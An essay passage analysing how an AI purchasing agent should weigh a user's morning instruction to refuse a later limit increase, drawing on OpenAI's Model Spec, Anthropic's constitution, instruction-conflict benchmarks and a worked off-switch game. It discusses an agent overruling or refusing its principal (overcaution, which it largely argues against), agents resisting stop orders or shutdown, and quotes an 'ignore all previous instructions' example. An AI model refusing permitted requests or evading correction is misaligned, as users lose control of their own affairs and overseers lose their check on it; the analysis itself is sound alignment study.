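OpenAI last revised its published rules for its models on 29 October 2026. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then instructions from the user. Within one level, an instruction lapses if a later message contradicts it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

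Read literally, this rule favours the evening message, because both messages come from the user. But in the 2025 version OpenAI also told models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and to ask for confirmation before a costly step if the user may have made a mistake or seems to want something else. The evening request fits this description, because she warned about it that morning. The agent would probably remind her of the warning, ask whether she still wants the increase, and raise the limit if she said yes. This protects her only weakly, because someone who is ready to argue for a lamp is also ready to confirm the increase.

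The same version required an agent to work within an agreed scope, which could include a maximum cost. In one example, a model planning a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000 and waits for approval before booking anything. The agent could not exceed the scope even if doing so seemed to be in the user's interest, but the original user or developer could change it. So if this agent noticed an email about a broken boiler, it could not raise the limit by itself, but its principal could tell it to.

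A developer could make the restriction harder for her to undo, because the developer's instructions outrank hers. In an example from OpenAI, a developer tells a maths tutor to offer hints and not solutions. The tutor should keep giving hints even when a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. A shopping app could offer a setting that blocks increases after nine in the evening and pass it to the model as a developer instruction. By switching it on, she would bind herself through the company that runs the app.

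The 2026 revision adds guidance on choices that people may regret. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that she might regret it and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The lamp collector's agent does not have to predict a decision, because she made one at breakfast, but she made it before she knew why she would later be asking. The passage therefore supports reminding her of that decision more clearly than it supports refusing her request.

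OpenAI also added a subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could matter if she wrote the morning message in a separate chat, because the agent might then have it only as a memory and treat it as evidence of her wishes instead of an instruction still in force.

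Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what a person wants, considering her immediate request, her deeper goals and her wellbeing. Claude should also respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and may voice concerns before doing as she asks. These considerations conflict on an auction night.

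Two other passages give some support to following the morning instruction. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful with requests to unlock behaviour than with requests to be more cautious. They also generally prefer judgment to strict rules, but accept that firm rules make sense when not having them would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". This second passage is about how Anthropic should guide its models, but a user who expects to argue her way past her own budget wants a firm rule for much the same reason.

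Anthropic and OpenAI both give special treatment to requests to stop. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop, Askell and colleagues want it to comply and to say so if it disagrees, because doing nothing is rarely harmful and the ability to stop a model is important for safety. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required agents to pass stop-work requests on to any other agents working for them. It also required a time limit on every scope, after which the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new one. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the 2026 version has a new section on human oversight, under which a model should remain correctable and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

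These documents describe what the companies aim for. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its rules, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### How models handle a change of mind

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested how eight models handle changing instructions in coding, database, action and mathematics tasks. In some conversations, the user accepted or rejected a proposed change to the task. Accuracy was 5.55 percentage points lower after an accepted change, and 8.06 points lower after a rejected one, than in conversations where no change was proposed.

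The models did about as badly when they got the original task, the proposal and the decision in a single message. Accuracy was then 5.74 points lower for accepted changes and 7.52 points lower for rejected ones than when the message stated only the final task. So the models had trouble working out which instruction was in force, even when they did not have to track a long conversation. (Spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by much more, 36.30 points, by itself.) The rejected changes are closer to the lamp collector's case, because the original instruction is supposed to stay in force despite a proposal to change it. But in coding, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 per cent accuracy in every multi-turn condition, so training models for long practical tasks may reduce the problem.

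*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave agents conflicting instructions from different sources. In one task, the model Qwen3.5-27B received five incompatible commands for retraining a system, one each from the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user's current request, a saved note and the result of a file search or similar tool. It listed all five, then chose "the most immediate and explicit instruction given in the current turn", which was the user's. If the lamp collector's agent stored her morning message as a note and behaved the same way, it would follow the evening message before considering her reason.

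This was a single answer from a model with its reasoning mode off. A larger Qwen model with reasoning on applied the priority numbers attached to two conflicting policies, so an explicit label can make a difference. Raising the number of instructions from two to twelve had no consistent effect, and clearly shifted the models' choices in only one of three model families.

Timing also affects which instruction a model follows best. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a coding test, models given all their instructions at once followed the first one best, while models given them over successive edits followed the last one best. The lamp collector's messages arrive hours apart, which probably favours the evening one. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

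An agent may also lose track of the morning message. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models keep to a user's constraints in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Accuracy declined as the conversations went on. When the researchers reset the constraints partway through, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. If she exchanges forty messages with her agent during the day, it may raise the limit only because the morning instruction has stopped affecting its answers. Like an official who grants an exception because he has mislaid the policy, the agent would not have used its discretion, though it might look flexible.

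None of these results concerns an instruction to disregard a later one. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests whether models notice and resolve conflicts within a user's instructions, but mainly ones that users create by accident, while the lamp collector created hers on purpose. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models respect the ranking of their instructions, covers only short, self-contained conflicts. According to the paper, a longer test would first have to specify how authorised instructions get updated and what counts as compliance as a conversation develops. Without those rules, a test cannot mark the agent right or wrong for refusing to pay for the boiler.

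### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents a simple mathematical model that helps show when an agent should let a person overrule it. The model has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether a certain action would be good for her. It moves first, and can act without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

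Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

People do make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she blocks a good action, and also the probability that she allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth:

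0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. The robot is wrong 40 per cent of the time when it acts alone, so it does better by deferring to anyone who is wrong less often. If the robot knew exactly what she wanted, it would have nothing to learn from her decision, so the value of the off switch depends on the robot's uncertainty.

In the lamp collector's case, the action is refusing her request. Raising the limit is worth 0, while refusing is worth +10 if she is about to buy a lamp she will regret and −10 if she really needs the money. The agent can refuse outright, raise the limit at once, or defer to her by reminding her of the morning message and letting her decide.

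Her morning message is evidence about *e*. On an ordinary evening, the agent might assume that she would judge such a request wrongly one time in ten. But she has told it that her judgment is much worse on auction nights. If the agent therefore raises its estimate of *e* from 0.1 to 0.5, it should refuse the request.

Both numbers are different for the boiler. Given the engineer's invoice, there is perhaps only a 20 per cent chance that refusing is right. The morning message gave no reason to think that she makes bad decisions about boilers, so *e* goes back to 0.1.

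| Situation | Chance that refusing is right | Her error rate *e* | Refuse | Raise at once | Remind her and let her decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, no morning message | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
| Lamp, after the morning message | 0.6 | 0.5 | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Boiler, after the morning message | 0.2 | 0.1 | −6 | 0 | **1** |

These probabilities are invented, but they show how the same instruction can justify refusing one request and not another. She gave the agent information about how she behaves at auctions, and the agent can infer little from it about how she behaves when the heating fails.

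### What the game leaves out

The agent has to estimate *e* and may get it wrong. If her true error rate is 0.1 and the agent puts it at 0.5, it refuses and gets 2 when it could have had 5. If the true rate is 0.5 and the agent puts it at 0.1, it defers and gets 1 when it could have had 2. In this example, distrusting a good judge loses three times as much as trusting a bad one. An agent that training has rewarded for keeping people within their budgets may also tend to overestimate how often they err. It will rarely find out, because a purchase that never happened leaves little evidence of whether it would have been good.

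*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised the model to cover any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, because its authors thought the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic. They proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. This simplifies the decision considerably, but an agent still has to estimate those statistics, and it may have only a few late-night messages as evidence.

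The worked example also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although stopping and proceeding usually carry different risks. Suppose the agent wants to place an order that has a 0.9 probability of gaining 10 and a 0.1 probability of emptying its principal's account, a loss of 100. Acting alone has an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1. If she can stop the order but errs 30 per cent of the time in each direction, deferring to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.3. The agent therefore has good reason to obey her order to stop, even though she errs three times as often as it would, because she prevents most of the disasters.

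The agent and its principal may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines this situation. Here, the agent may know what similar lamps have sold for, while she knows how cold the house is. The agent can improve her decision by reminding her of the morning message and telling her what the lamp is worth before she decides.

More fundamentally, the game omits her right to decide. It counts only outcomes, so with the original figures the agent should overrule anyone who errs more than 40 per cent of the time, whether or not they asked to be overruled. Few people would accept that from shopping software. Adults may waste their own money, and OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide for people what would be best for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that even benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue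 on their own.

The morning message is therefore permission as well as evidence about *e*. If she had never sent it, an agent that thought just as poorly of her judgment should warn her about the lamp and then raise the limit.

### Answering the evening message

Her agent should first listen, as the minister had to in *British Oxygen*, by reading the evening message and taking in her reason before it answers. Her instruction to refuse whatever she said did not forbid reading, and the agent has to read the message to know whether it concerns a boiler or a lamp.

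The agent should then treat the morning message as a rule of thumb that makes it require more confidence before granting an exception. On any other evening, her request would be reason enough to raise the limit. Tonight the agent should be, say, 90 per cent sure that she would later want the exception to have been made. Her words "whatever I say" are a good reason to set the threshold high. A court would be suspicious of a public authority that required near certainty before making an exception, but she is free to require it because the money is hers.

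The next step is to ask whether her reason is new, meaning that she did not have it in mind that morning. If she writes that this lamp is the last of its kind, or that she has had a good month at work, that is the sort of argument she expected to make. The boiler is a new reason, but someone who knows her agent will yield to a new reason can invent one.

The agent can make a narrow exception. It could ask for the engineer's invoice, pay him the £650 directly, and keep the limit at £300 for everything else. She then couldn't use a false story about the boiler to get money for a lamp, so the agent doesn't need to be as sure that she is telling the truth.

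The agent has a harder decision if she gives no reason and writes only, "I remember what I told you this morning, and I take it back." Those words would have been enough for the boat owner's broker. But if they always work, nobody can use an agent to guard against a foreseen lapse, since typing them takes a few seconds.

A delay is a reasonable compromise. The agent could accept that she has withdrawn the instruction and raise the limit at nine the next morning. She would remain in control of her money, and the auction would be over by then. The delay is easier to defend if she agreed to it beforehand. The agent could avoid much of the difficulty by replying to her morning message to ask what counts as an emergency and when the instruction expires.

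### An order to stop, a stranger and a flatmate

Suppose instead that she writes in the morning, "Tonight I will lose my nerve and tell you to stop bidding. Carry on, whatever I say." At ten she tells the agent to stop. It should stop, even if it thinks she has merely lost her nerve, because she can probably find another lamp but may not be able to return one she no longer wants. It should also stop because, in general, if an agent may treat an order to stop as a sign of bad judgment, people lose their main check on it when the agent is the one that is mistaken.

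Stopping can cause harm, for example if the agent has cancelled her home insurance but not yet bought the new policy. It should tell her about the gap and ask whether she wants it to finish. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI wanted agents to prepare for interruptions by backing up their work before irreversible steps and recording what they had done.

An agent that stops acting should remain open to instructions. Harms (2026), in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, discusses an agent whose principal appears to have died. He used to think the agent should shut itself down, but now thinks it should become passive while remaining aware of the world, because people can correct a mistaken agent more easily if they can still reach it. The bidding agent should similarly stop placing bids but remain able to receive a message telling it to carry on.

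She could phrase her request for a higher limit as an order to "stop refusing", but the wording should not matter. An order to stop deserves special treatment because it leads the agent to do less in the world, whereas this one would lead it to spend more.

The evening message might also come from someone else who has her phone, such as her teenage son or a thief. If so, the agent can refuse without ignoring its principal, and she may have written the morning message partly for this reason. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, only the original user or developer can widen an agreed scope, and an agent unsure where an instruction came from should seek confirmation before taking a costly step. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to be less wary of an unverified message that asks for more caution, since Claude would follow such a request even from an ordinary user. So her agent can obey an order to stop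 bidding without much checking, but it should ask for a passcode or other proof before raising the limit.

Finally, somebody else may have relied on the morning message. Suppose she showed it to the flatmate she was planning a holiday with, and the flatmate felt safe enough to pay a non-refundable £200 deposit. If she now spends her share on a lamp, the holiday falls through. The damages-only approach suggests that she should be free to raise the limit but should repay the £200. A court might not make her pay, since casual assurances between friends often do not amount to a contract. The agent should mention the deposit before she decides, because repaying it would add £200 to what she spends on the lamp.

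The agent should not refuse on the flatmate's behalf, because the flatmate is not its principal. But if the user and the flatmate share the account and have agreed that neither can raise the limit alone, the flatmate is a principal too, and the agent needs the flatmate's approval as well as the evening message.
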